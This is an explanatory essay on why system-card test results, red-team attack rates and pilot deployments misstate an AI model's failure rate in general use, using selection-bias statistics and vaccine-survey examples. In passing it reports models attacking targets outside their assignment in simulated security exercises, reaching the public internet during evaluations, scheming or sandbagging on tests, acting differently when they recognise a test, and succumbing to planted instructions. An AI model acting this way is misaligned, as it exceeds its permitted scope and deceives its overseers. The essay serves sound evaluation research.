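# When developer-run evaluations, red-team access and pilot deployments show how an AI model behaves in general

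## What developers measure before release, and what a claim about general behaviour requires

Companies that develop large AI models test them before release and publish much of what they find in a system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests. The sponsor of an evaluation is whoever runs the tests or pays for them, usually the developer. Many of the findings are rates, such as how often the model gave a disallowed answer or took an action the user had not asked for. People who read the card tend to want a different rate, which is how often the model will misbehave once it is in general use.

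Suppose a model fails in 20% of red-team attempts, where testers deliberately try to make it misbehave to find its faults, and in 0.1% of conversations during a trial with invited users. Both figures can be correct, but neither is the model's failure rate in general use, and an average of the two would match that rate only by luck. The trial users might be lawyers and programmers doing ordinary work at firms the developer picked. The public includes a few people like the red-team testers and some like the trial users, but a great many who resemble neither.

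OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives two harassment rates for the same model that differ by a factor of about 450. The model broke the company's harassment policy in 21% of cases on a set of deliberately hard prompts, and in an estimated 0.047% of outputs on conversations that broadly resembled recent ChatGPT traffic.

The exposed group is the people, prompts and settings included in a test of the model. The target population is the users, conversations and conditions that a claim about the model covers, and the target rate is how often the behaviour occurs in that population. Selection bias is the difference between the measured rate and the target rate that arises when a case's chance of entering the exposed group is related to whether the model fails on it.

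### Four sources of evidence

A fixed prompt set is a list of test prompts that the developer runs on each new model, often with another model as grader. No user takes part, and the developer decides how hard the prompts are. In the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that its recent models handled its standard set of disallowed requests almost perfectly, so it built a harder set that could still show differences between models. Because the harder set centres on conversations in which existing models had done badly, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on it "are not representative of average production traffic". Error rates on the card's test of factual accuracy are also unrepresentative, because the test reuses conversations that users had flagged as containing errors.

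With red-team access, the developer lets chosen people or automated programs attack the model and reports an attack success rate, which is the share of deliberate attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran alignment tests, and Apollo had three days for its work. Testers like these have more skill and patience than nearly all users, but they may have less time than a determined criminal.

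A pilot deployment is a release to a limited group of users or sites before general release. Participants do real work with the model, but the developer has usually chosen them. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5 before its public release, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI publishes GPT-5.5 system card detailing safety testing*. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra quoted the legal AI company Harvey on its early testing and the trading firm Jane Street on coding. A developer can also run a small comparison test within a pilot by giving the new model to a random half of the users and the old one to the rest. Random assignment makes the two halves similar to each other but doesn't make either representative of the public.

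Recorded user traffic comes closest to general use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe deployment simulation, the method OpenAI uses. They take de-identified conversations that users had with an earlier model, keep everything up to a given user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader then counts the failures. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations, all from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, employee traffic, and all use through the API, the coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Enterprise, which would exclude a hospital with an Enterprise account. Williams and colleagues say their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

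### What a claim has to specify

The claim "the model rarely harasses people" is too loose to check. Anyone making such a claim must at least define the behaviour and say who or what grades it. In the GPT-5.4 card of March 2026, the older GPT-5.1 fails on 16.3% of the hard prompts about non-violent illicit behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published that July, gives GPT-5.1 a failure rate of 1.0% in the same category. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time and that figures for older models come from recent versions of them. Any of these changes could explain the sixteenfold drop in the reported failure rate of a model that had been out for months.

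The rate of bad behaviour also depends on whether it is measured per reply, per conversation or per user. In a hypothetical week, 1,000 users hold 10,000 conversations and receive 100,000 replies, of which 50 are bad. The bad replies fall in 40 conversations, and 30 users see at least one, so the rate is 0.05% of replies, 0.4% of conversations or 3% of users.

| Unit counted | Failures | Total | Rate |
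|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 50 | 100,000 | 0.05% |
| Conversation | 40 | 10,000 | 0.4% |
| User | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |

The model is the same in every row, yet the last rate is sixty times the first. A reader can't convert one rate into another without knowing how the failures are spread across conversations and users. If one user had received all 50 bad replies in one long conversation, the rate per reply would still be 0.05%, but the rate per conversation would be 0.01% and the rate per user 0.1%.

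System cards mix these units. OpenAI grades the final reply in its standard tests but counts every assistant message in its simulated mental-health conversations. Its traffic forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, is about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns. If violations fell evenly, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* turns would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the rate per turn, or roughly 8% for someone with 1,000 turns in a year. They almost certainly fall unevenly, because people who ask for abusive text will see far more of it than people who ask for recipes.

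Attack results have the same difficulty. OpenAI reports a success rate of 8.5% for Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks on GPT-6 Astra through planted instructions. This is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds. The success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 0.57% (8.5% divided by 15), if only one attempt succeeds in each scenario where any do, to 8.5%, if all 15 succeed in those scenarios.

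The target population needs to be defined with the same care, including the instructions under which the model works. In simulated security exercises, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A claim about "security work" in general would have to include how often real users write the more explicit instruction. The period covered by the claim also matters. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical behaviour, the measured rate varied more within one model's time in service than between one model and its successor, though changes to system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and other adjustments during that time make the comparison harder to interpret.

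Finally, a claim about general behaviour has to specify whether it describes a model, meaning the trained network, or a product, which also includes the system prompt, filters, monitors and anything else between the network and the user. OpenAI runs its hard-prompt tests on the bare model and expects lower rates of misbehaviour in the finished product. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface without a system prompt. One model can also become two products. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* explains that both are the same model, but Fable has added classifiers. Anthropic designed Fable's safeguards to block certain risky exchanges that could serve attack as well as defence.

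The distinction can also change how two models compare. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, the bare GPT-5.6 Sol produced an unwanted outcome in 18.8% of cases and the bare GPT-6 Astra in 3.4%. With the policy that tells the model when to ask the user's permission, which users get by default, the figures were 8.0% and 3.0%. The policy helped Sol more, so the ratio between their rates fell from more than five to less than three. Outside testers face a related problem when a product passes hard questions to another model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, describes how the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5. One set included the answers that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave in Fable's place, so it describes the product customers use. The other counted every refusal as a failure, which is closer to a score for Fable alone.

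### External validity

Researchers who design psychological and educational tests have argued about this sort of inference for decades, and AI researchers have recently adopted their terms. Validity, in their sense, is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a test score. It depends on how the score is used, so the same test can be valid for a narrow claim but not for a broad one. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. It separates claims about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, from claims about a construct, such as trustworthiness, which an evaluator can measure only indirectly, through indicators. The rate of harassing replies is a criterion, at least once someone has set the policy and chosen the grader.

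Salaudeen and colleagues argue that two questions matter most for a claim about a criterion the evaluator has measured directly. The first is whether the test cases cover the relevant range. The second, the question of external validity, is whether the result holds outside the setting that produced it. They list unrepresentative samples, unrealistic test conditions and change over time among the threats to external validity. All three appear in the four sources above, in different proportions. For example, unrepresentative sampling is a serious problem for a hard prompt set, while change over time is the main problem for traffic recorded last spring.

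Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, argue from the history of other industries. Drug companies test in stages before sale, and health authorities go on collecting reports of side effects afterwards, because some harms show up only in groups that the trials barely covered. Such reports helped to reveal myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination, which affected males aged 12 to 17 the most. The comparison is useful but makes AI evaluation look somewhat easier than it is, because a drug has an intended use, and so at least a rough list of the people who will take it. Weidinger and colleagues note that developers deliberately leave the uses of a generative model open, which makes it hard to say what a test should measure. Developers defining the target population therefore have to guess, in part,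 what people will do with the model.

### Four kinds of claim

Different kinds of claim require different degrees of external validity. A claim that a behaviour can occur requires the least, because one genuine instance is enough. The sample can be biased, and it is sensible to search where failures are likely. The UK institute's 60 runs show that Astra can attack outside targets in a simulation. It is less certain whether Astra would attack real targets, since a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

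A claim that the behaviour occurs at rate *p* is much harder to support. It requires an exposed group that resembles the target population, or a defensible correction for any differences. A rate from hard prompts cannot be treated as a ceiling for ordinary use, even if ordinary use seems easier. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts about non-violent illicit behaviour, but an estimated 10 per 100,000 in representative traffic.

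The third kind of claim is that the behaviour is rarer than in the previous model. This looks safer, because both models take the same test and one might expect the bias to cancel. It cancels only if the new model's advantage is about the same on the test prompts as in ordinary use. The GPT-5.4 card allows a check, with failure rates here worked out from its scores:

| Category | Hard prompts: GPT-5.2 | Hard prompts: GPT-5.4 | Traffic, per 100,000: GPT-5.2 | Traffic, per 100,000: GPT-5.4 |
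|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 19.0% | 21.0% | 55.9 | 46.6 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% | 6.7% | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| Hate | 2.1% | 5.7% | 27.1 | 20.1 |
| Violence | 9.1% | 16.9% | 10.8 | 13.3 |

In the first three rows, the newer model looks worse on hard prompts but better in traffic. The same is true for sexual content involving minors, so the results reverse in four of the nine categories that the card covers with both hard prompts and traffic. Some of this may be noise, as OpenAI describes the two models as generally on par on the hard prompts. By contrast, a test set built from older models' failures will make those models look bad, and OpenAI says that it expected low scores from GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks written to defeat earlier models.

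The fourth kind of claim is that the behaviour is rarer than some safety threshold. It requires good grounds for an upper limit rather than an exact rate, but the limit is often so low that the evaluator needs an enormous number of cases. For example, Williams and colleagues committed in advance to the claim that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% (3 in 100,000) or more. A model can also pass a threshold while getting worse. OpenAI forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40% from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0.05% to 0.07%, and concluded that the model still met its safety bar. To judge that conclusion, a reader needs to know where the developer set the bar and how good the forecast is.

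## How the choice of who is exposed changes a measured rate

A model's overall failure rate depends on both the model and who uses it. Suppose a million people each hold one conversation with a chatbot after its release. Ordinary users make up 90% of them, and the model fails in 0.1% of their conversations. Another 8% are in distress, and the model fails in 2% of theirs. The remaining 2% are hostile users who try to extract harmful answers and succeed in 20% of their conversations. These figures are hypothetical, but the mix of users affects the overall failure rate of any model that fails more often with some people than with others.

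### The rate as a weighted sum

To get the overall rate, multiply each group's share of the users by the failure rate in that group, and add the results:

*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + *w*₃*r*₃

Here *w* is a group's share and *r* is its failure rate. For the target population, the overall failure rate is 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.08 × 2% + 0.02 × 20% = 0.09% + 0.16% + 0.40% = 0.65%. Hostile users make up 2% of this population but account for more than 60% of the failures.

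Now suppose the developer runs a pilot in which 99.5% of the users are ordinary, 0.5% are in distress and none are hostile. It also hires a red team made up only of hostile users.

| Exposed group | Ordinary | In distress | Hostile | Measured rate | Against the target rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.65% | – |
| Pilot | 99.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.11% | about 6 times too low |
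| Red team | 0% | 0% | 100% | 20% | about 30 times too high |

Each group's contribution to the pilot's error is the difference between its share in the pilot and in the target population, multiplied by its failure rate. The surplus of ordinary users adds about 0.01 percentage points to the measured rate, the shortage of distressed users removes 0.15, and the absence of hostile users removes 0.40. So even if the developer recruited distressed users until they made up the correct 8%, with ordinary users as the other 92%, the pilot would show a rate of only 0.25%.

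The developer also has to estimate each group's share of the population. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that for open-ended chat, writing down a distribution of inputs doesn't establish that future conversations will follow it. What people type depends on their own choices, the model's replies and the design of the interface. In the example, if hostile users were 1% of the population and ordinary users 91%, the target rate would be 0.45%. A developer that knew every group's failure rate exactly could still get the target rate wrong by about a third by misjudging the size of one small group.

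Selection also happens within groups. The distressed people who sign up for a pilot may be coping better than those who don't, in which case the model will fail with fewer than 2% of those who sign up. The developer could split the group further, such as by severity, but it would never be sure that it had split enough. A description of the error that doesn't depend on groups is therefore helpful.

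### Meng's identity

In 2018 the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave such a description. For any sample of *n* people from a population of *N*, however they came to be in it:

sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

For a failure rate, each person's outcome is 1 if the model fails with them and 0 if it doesn't. The measured rate is the average outcome among the people exposed to the model, and the target rate is the average across the target population.

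The term *ρ*, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and having the outcome. It is zero if inclusion is unrelated to failure, and negative if people for whom the model fails are less likely to be in the sample.

The middle term depends on how much of the population the sample covers. It is zero when the sample includes everyone, and √999, or about 31.6, when the sample is 1,000 pilot users out of a million.

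The last term, *σ*, is the standard deviation of the outcome across people. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 0.080 when *p* is 0.65%. If the model failed with everybody or with nobody, *σ* would be zero and any sample would give the correct rate.

The pilot's error is 0.11% minus 0.65%, or about −0.0054 as a proportion. The product of the last two terms is 31.6 × 0.080 ≈ 2.54. Dividing −0.0054 by 2.54 gives a correlation of about −0.002, which is enough to understate the failure rate sixfold.

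Because failures are rare here and the pilot is small, any negative correlation has to be close to zero, so one of that size can matter even though most researchers would dismiss it. Even a pilot with no failures would have a correlation of only −0.0026. The chances of inclusion are easier to interpret. A person with whom the model would fail had about a 0.017% chance of being in the pilot, compared with about 0.10% for everyone else.

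The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the developer chose its users, but it requires correctly recorded outcomes. If an automated grader misses some failures, *ρ* will reflect the grader's mistakes as well as the selection.

A more serious limitation is that nobody can estimate *ρ* from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample was included and a correlation with inclusion can't be calculated unless inclusion varies. Meng suggests borrowing values from similar past studies where the true result later became known, as it does after an election. A developer could do something similar by comparing its earlier pilots with what happened after release, but only if it measured the same behaviour in the same way both times.

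### Why a larger sample does not cure the bias

Suppose the developer expands the pilot from 1,000 users to 100,000 with the same mix of people. The expected rate is still 0.11%. With 1,000 users, the developer would see about one failure, and the usual 95% confidence interval would extend to about 0.56%, just below the true 0.65%. With 100,000 users, it would see about 110 failures, and the interval would run from roughly 0.09% to 0.13%. The larger pilot makes the developer far more confident in a figure that is just as wrong, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox.

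He expresses the loss of accuracy as an effective sample size, the number of people in a simple random sample that would typically be as far off. When bias accounts for nearly all of the error, this is approximately *σ*² divided by the squared error. The pilot's effective sample size is about 220, whether it has 1,000 users or 100,000. The red team does worse than a random sample of one. Its rate is 19 percentage points too high, while testing one randomly chosen user and reporting either 0% or 100% gives a typical error of about 8 points.

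Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. He guessed that the polls of the final weeks, put together, might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2,315,570 people. He then supposed that Trump supporters were slightly less likely to respond than other voters, about 0.95% against 1.05%. The correlation between supporting Trump and responding is then about −0.005, in line with what he found in a large election survey that he could check against the actual vote. With this correlation, the 2.3 million responses give an estimate about as accurate as 400 random ones would. The margin of error is around 5 percentage points, compared with 0.06 for a random sample of 2.3 million.

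The size of the population also matters when a sample isn't random. A random sample of 1,000 is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one, because random selection keeps *ρ* down to around 1/√*N*, which shrinks as the population grows. Without random selection, there is no reason for *ρ* to shrink. Meng shows that the error, counted in the standard errors of a random sample of the same size, equals *ρ* × √(*N* − 1). The pilot of 1,000 out of a million is off by about 2 standard errors. If the chatbot had 100 million users and the developer again enrolled one in a thousand with the same mix, the rate would still be 0.54 points too low, but that would be 21 standard errors.

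A larger sample eventually helps, if it includes nearly the whole population. Meng calculates that, with a correlation of 0.05, even data on half of all eligible US voters, about 115 million people, would give no more accurate an estimate than 400 responses from randomly chosen voters.

### The vaccine surveys

Researchers can rarely check a biased sample against the truth, but they could for Covid-19 vaccination in the United States because officials counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021), Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues compared three online surveys with the official count of adults who had received a first dose.

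The largest of three early vaccination surveys recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By May 2021, its estimate of the vaccination rate was 70%, 17 percentage points above the official 53%, according to Harvard's *2 early vaccination surveys worse than worthless thanks to 'big data paradox'*. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. The third survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had only about 1,000 responses per wave, but its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size in April was less than 10.

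Education is part of the explanation. People without a college degree were less likely to have been vaccinated, and their share of the Facebook survey was nearly 20 points too low, even after adjustments for age and gender. Reweighting on known traits did not fully solve the problem, because the Census Bureau adjusted for education and race and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Ipsos had put more of its effort into recruitment. It drew its panel from a random sample of postal addresses and lent tablets to people who had no internet at home. But small surveys were not always accurate. Two of the three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues looked at missed the official figure.

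The Facebook survey was less accurate in India. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) reports a median error of 39 percentage points there, which made a typical week's 25,000 responses about as informative as two from a random sample.

As with these surveys, people decide whether to take part in an AI pilot, and their reasons may be connected to the outcome. The main difference is that vaccination was common and model failures are usually rare. The Facebook survey overstated vaccination by 17 percentage points, which is about a third of the true figure. The pilot in the example is off by only about half a point, but that is enough to make its rate wrong by a factor of six. When failures are rare, a small error in percentage points can make a model seem several times safer than it is.

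### How users change what a model delivers

A developer often can't measure a group's failure rate by typing in the questions that the group tends to ask, because the result also depends on what users leave out and what they do with the answer. The weighted sum doesn't account for this, since it treats each group's rate as fixed.

The clearest measurement comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an Oxford-led study of 1,298 UK adults, recruited to match the national population. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever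 they would normally use, which was mostly a search engine or a health website. They collected 600 responses for each of the four arms.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

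If a missed condition counts as a failure, the failure rate is about 5% when researchers type in the scenario and more than 65% when members of the public describe it. Part of the gap arose because participants left out necessary details, as they did in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Across all the conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases. Participants were also not good at picking out the correct conditions from the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.2 per conversation, about a third of them correct.

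Bean and colleagues also tested using another model to play the patient, which would spare a developer the expense of recruiting people. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants, and their scores in a given scenario had no relationship to how well real people did in it. Scores on medical exam questions were also a poor guide to how well real people did. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while fewer than 20% of its users got the answer right.

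The study used models from 2024, which are now well out of date, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also reading about symptoms rather than having them. A sick person knows more about the symptoms than a written scenario contains, but may be frightened or confused, so real patients could do better or worse than the participants did. The gap is so large that these limitations probably don't explain all of it.

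The same advice can be safe for one person and unsafe for another. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and had another model score its safety from 1 to 7. When the scoring model had no information about the user, the advice averaged about 5, which counts as safe. When it also had a profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with low income, chronic illness and little support, the same advice averaged about 3, or somewhat unsafe. Giving the advising model some of these details in the user's question did not fully close the gap. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the scores against human experts, so the exact values deserve some caution. But a grader who sees only the transcript would probably miss many such failures, so a pilot could underestimate the rate of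 unsafe advice to vulnerable users even if it enrolled the right number of them.

### When a biased sample still ranks two models correctly

Many decisions need only a comparison, such as whether a new model is safer than the one it replaces. A biased sample can be good enough for that. The table below lists the example model, now called A, and three other hypothetical models. The last three columns use the same mixes of users as before.

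| Model | Ordinary | In distress | Hostile | Pilot | Red team | Target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 0.11% | 20% | 0.65% |
| B | 0.05% | 1% | 10% | 0.05% | 10% | 0.33% |
| C | 0.2% | 2% | 5% | 0.21% | 5% | 0.44% |
| D | 0.1% | 10% | 10% | 0.15% | 10% | 1.09% |

Model B fails half as often as model A in every group, so any mix of users will put B ahead, apart from chance. When one model is better in every group, the choice of users can distort the size of its lead but not which model is ahead.

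Model C fails twice as often as A with ordinary users but a quarter as often with hostile ones. The pilot has no hostile users, so it favours A, although C is safer in the target population. The red team correctly ranks C as safer than A, but wrongly ranks D as safer than A. Model D fails less often than A with hostile users but far more often with people in distress, whom the red team doesn't include. The pilot ranks A as safer than D, but with 1,000 users per model the expected difference is less than half a failure, which is too small to notice.

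A does better than C by 0.1 percentage points with ordinary users but worse by 15 points with hostile users, so A is safer overall only if there are more than 150 ordinary users for every hostile one. The target population has 45, so C is safer there. A developer choosing between them needs good evidence of whether the ratio is above or below 150, but doesn't need the exact number of hostile users.

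Meng's identity also applies to comparisons between models. Suppose the outcome for each user is 1 if only model A would fail, −1 if only model C would, and 0 if both or neither would. The comparison is then wrong only to the extent that inclusion in the sample correlates with this outcome. A pilot can badly under-represent the people with whom models fail and still compare two models well, provided that including the missing people would raise both models' failure rates by about the same amount.

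When Yang and colleagues used the Facebook vaccine survey to estimate the weekly rise in US vaccination instead of the total so far, the median error fell from 12.8 percentage points to 0.7, and the effective sample size rose from 15 to about 10,000. The survey also correctly showed that women were more likely than men to be vaccinated, though it understated the gap.

Reinhart and Tibshirani, who ran the survey, had already made a similar argument in *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an early version of Bradley and colleagues' paper. They said they had designed the survey to detect trends and compare places, which it could do as long as the bias stayed about the same. Bradley and colleagues objected that the bias didn't stay the same, since the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. An error of 0.7 points is small for one week, so comparisons over a short period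 were fairly safe. But if the error always goes in the same direction, it adds up to about ten points over the 14 weeks that Yang and colleagues studied, which makes comparisons over several months unreliable.

This is a reason to test the old and new AI models on the same users at the same time. Comparing this year's pilot with last year's is riskier, because the pilot sites may have changed. If distressed users made up 0.5% of last year's pilot and 5% of this year's, and the rest were ordinary users, model A's measured rate would rise from 0.11% to about 0.20% without any change in the model.

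A ranking is also less reliable when the things being ranked are close together. In late March 2021, most US adults were not yet eligible for the vaccine, and states had similar vaccination rates. The Facebook survey's ranking of the states had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with official figures, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. By May the states' rates differed more, and the correlation was 0.78. Reinhart and Tibshirani calculated that even a random sample of 20,000 people would barely have reached 0.5 in March.

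AI benchmarks show much the same pattern. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their order, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) shows that none of the top 13 models moved by more than one place in one version of the new test. For language models, *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) found that changing the mix of questions reversed only 2.5% to 4.2% of comparisons between models from different families. But about a third of the nearly tied pairs reversed on one common-sense reasoning test.

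Relying on the same stability for safety failures would be risky. Like model B, a better image classifier tends to do better on both easy and hard images. Safety training can produce models like C and D, because a change that makes a model more cautious with hostile users may also make it less helpful to someone in distress. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 may be a real example, since in four categories of harm, whichever model did better on hard prompts did worse on ordinary traffic.

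The language of a test can also reverse how models rank. *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges* (2026) tested models as graders of other systems' work in eight languages, and the order within 7 of 15 pairs of models depended on the language. GPT-4o was 36 points ahead of GPT-5.4 in English and 11 points behind in Spanish. A developer that tested only in English would not have seen these reversals.

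Which models people prefer depends partly on their age. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models in conversations on topics they chose. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, about twice as much as for ethnicity or political affiliation. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. These are preferences, not failure rates, and participants seem to have found safety especially hard to judge. They declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, against 10% when choosing an overall winner.

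It is hard to predict whether a ranking of models will hold on new data. *Benchmarking the Domain Gap* (2026) ranked models that read images from a swallowed camera, then tested them on data from two other sources. The ranking held up better on one source than on the other, and the model originally ranked eighth came second on one of them. A hospital could not have told from the original ranking which of the two sources its own patients would resemble.

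## What the sponsor decides, and what outside evaluators can check

The pilot in the last section's example understated the failure rate because it had no hostile users and too few in distress. A real developer chooses who joins its pilots, and it makes similar choices about every other test it runs or pays for. These choices can shift the reported rate even when the developer has a sensible reason for each one.

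### Seven decisions that can shift a rate

**Who tests the model.** The measured rate is higher when skilled attackers test the model and lower when friendly business partners do. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, interviewed 16 experts for *Under the radar?* (2024) and found that evaluators with no existing relationship to a company had limited access to its models. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to soften its criticism, though nobody knows how much this matters. A system card often names the outside testers, but readers can rarely tell from it who else asked for access or declined it.

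*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-offs in choosing which version of a model outside evaluators see. A version without safety measures will usually give more harmful answers than the finished product. But early versions can also be harder to use and less capable, so tests may underestimate what the model could help an attacker do. Only the released product has all its protections, including the enforcement of usage policies, and by then the public is using it too.

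In security testing, the model tested can differ greatly from the one deployed. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that its models had reached the public internet during outside evaluations, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, and said the tests used weaker safeguards than ordinary deployment. A failure rate from such a test would probably overstate how often the model fails for ordinary users. If the card describes the version tested and its safeguards, a reader can allow for this, but can't calculate how much difference they make.

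**Length of access.** Suppose a team has a 10% chance each day of finding a particular serious fault. It has a 27% chance of finding it within three days, the time Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra, and an 88% chance within twenty. Short access therefore makes a model look safer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release. One company answered more than three weeks and another more than two. Those are maximums, so a typical evaluator may have had much less time. Readers can judge the effect of short access only if someone publishes the dates when access began and ended.

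OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first decisions about which topics to test, and outside testers then narrow or widen them, according to Ahmad and colleagues. The company gave priority to science, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, and to misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Those choices are reasonable, but the measured failure rate leaves out failures on topics that nobody tests. If a model fails 1% of the time on five topics and 10% of the time on a sixth, and users raise all six equally often, the true failure rate is 2.5%. Testing only the first five would give a rate of 1%.

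A topic missing from a card may well be one that matters to vulnerable people. Ren, Cheon and Li (*Organization Matters*, 2025) interviewed 17 people who did red teaming or related work in China and found that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. Readers can see which topics a card covers and can sometimes guess what is missing, but they have no failure rate for the missing topics.

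The sponsor decides what data outside evaluators receive, and some faults show up only in records that the developer holds. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that several outside organisations could read GPT-5's reasoning as well as its answers, which helped them spot cases where the model schemed or deliberately did badly on a test. Evaluators who see only answers would miss some of these cases and underestimate how often they occur. Evaluators without usage records can measure how often the model fails with a certain kind of user, but not how common such users are.

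OpenAI's outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI has released, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and whatever the assessor discovers by using those models. One excerpt lifts the restriction for academic work on publicly available versions, so it helps only after release.

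The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire listed several arrangements for companies to choose from, ranging from independent publication without approval to a report that the company edits and publishes itself. If a developer can block a report, published rates of bad behavior will tend to be too low, because the developer has more reason to block bad results than good ones. Readers have almost no way to tell that a report was blocked.

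The developer decides which tests to include in the system card, how to group them and which grader to trust. These choices usually favour the model, though OpenAI's hard-prompt results make it look worse. A reader could detect selective reporting by comparing the card with a list of planned tests the developer published beforehand. Williams and colleagues did something close to this when they committed in advance to their predictions for GPT-5.4, but system cards don't normally come with such a list.

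### Evidence from medicine

Medicine has far more evidence than AI on whether a study's sponsor affects its result, because companies, governments and charities have all paid for trials of drugs and devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, covered 75 papers that compared trials by source of funding.

| Outcome | Risk ratio, industry against other funding | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
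|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment appeared to work | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusion favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60% of independently funded studies found a treatment worked, about 76% of industry-funded ones would. It doesn't mean the treatment looked 27% more effective. The reviewers couldn't combine the papers on effect size because those papers reported their data in different ways and their results varied.

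The row on harms is the closest comparison for AI failure rates, but also the weakest. It is based on four papers, and its interval is compatible with sponsors reporting harms either more or less favourably than others do. The review therefore supports a general suspicion of sponsored results better than any particular correction to a failure rate.

Standard checks of study quality did not explain the difference. Industry studies were no worse at randomising patients or following them up, and they did better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), a Medical Xpress summary of the review, lists other places where bias could enter: the framing of the question, the design, conduct and analysis of the study, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions.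 Companies may also pay for large trials mainly when they already expect a drug to work, which would raise the share of favourable results even if the trials themselves were not distorted.

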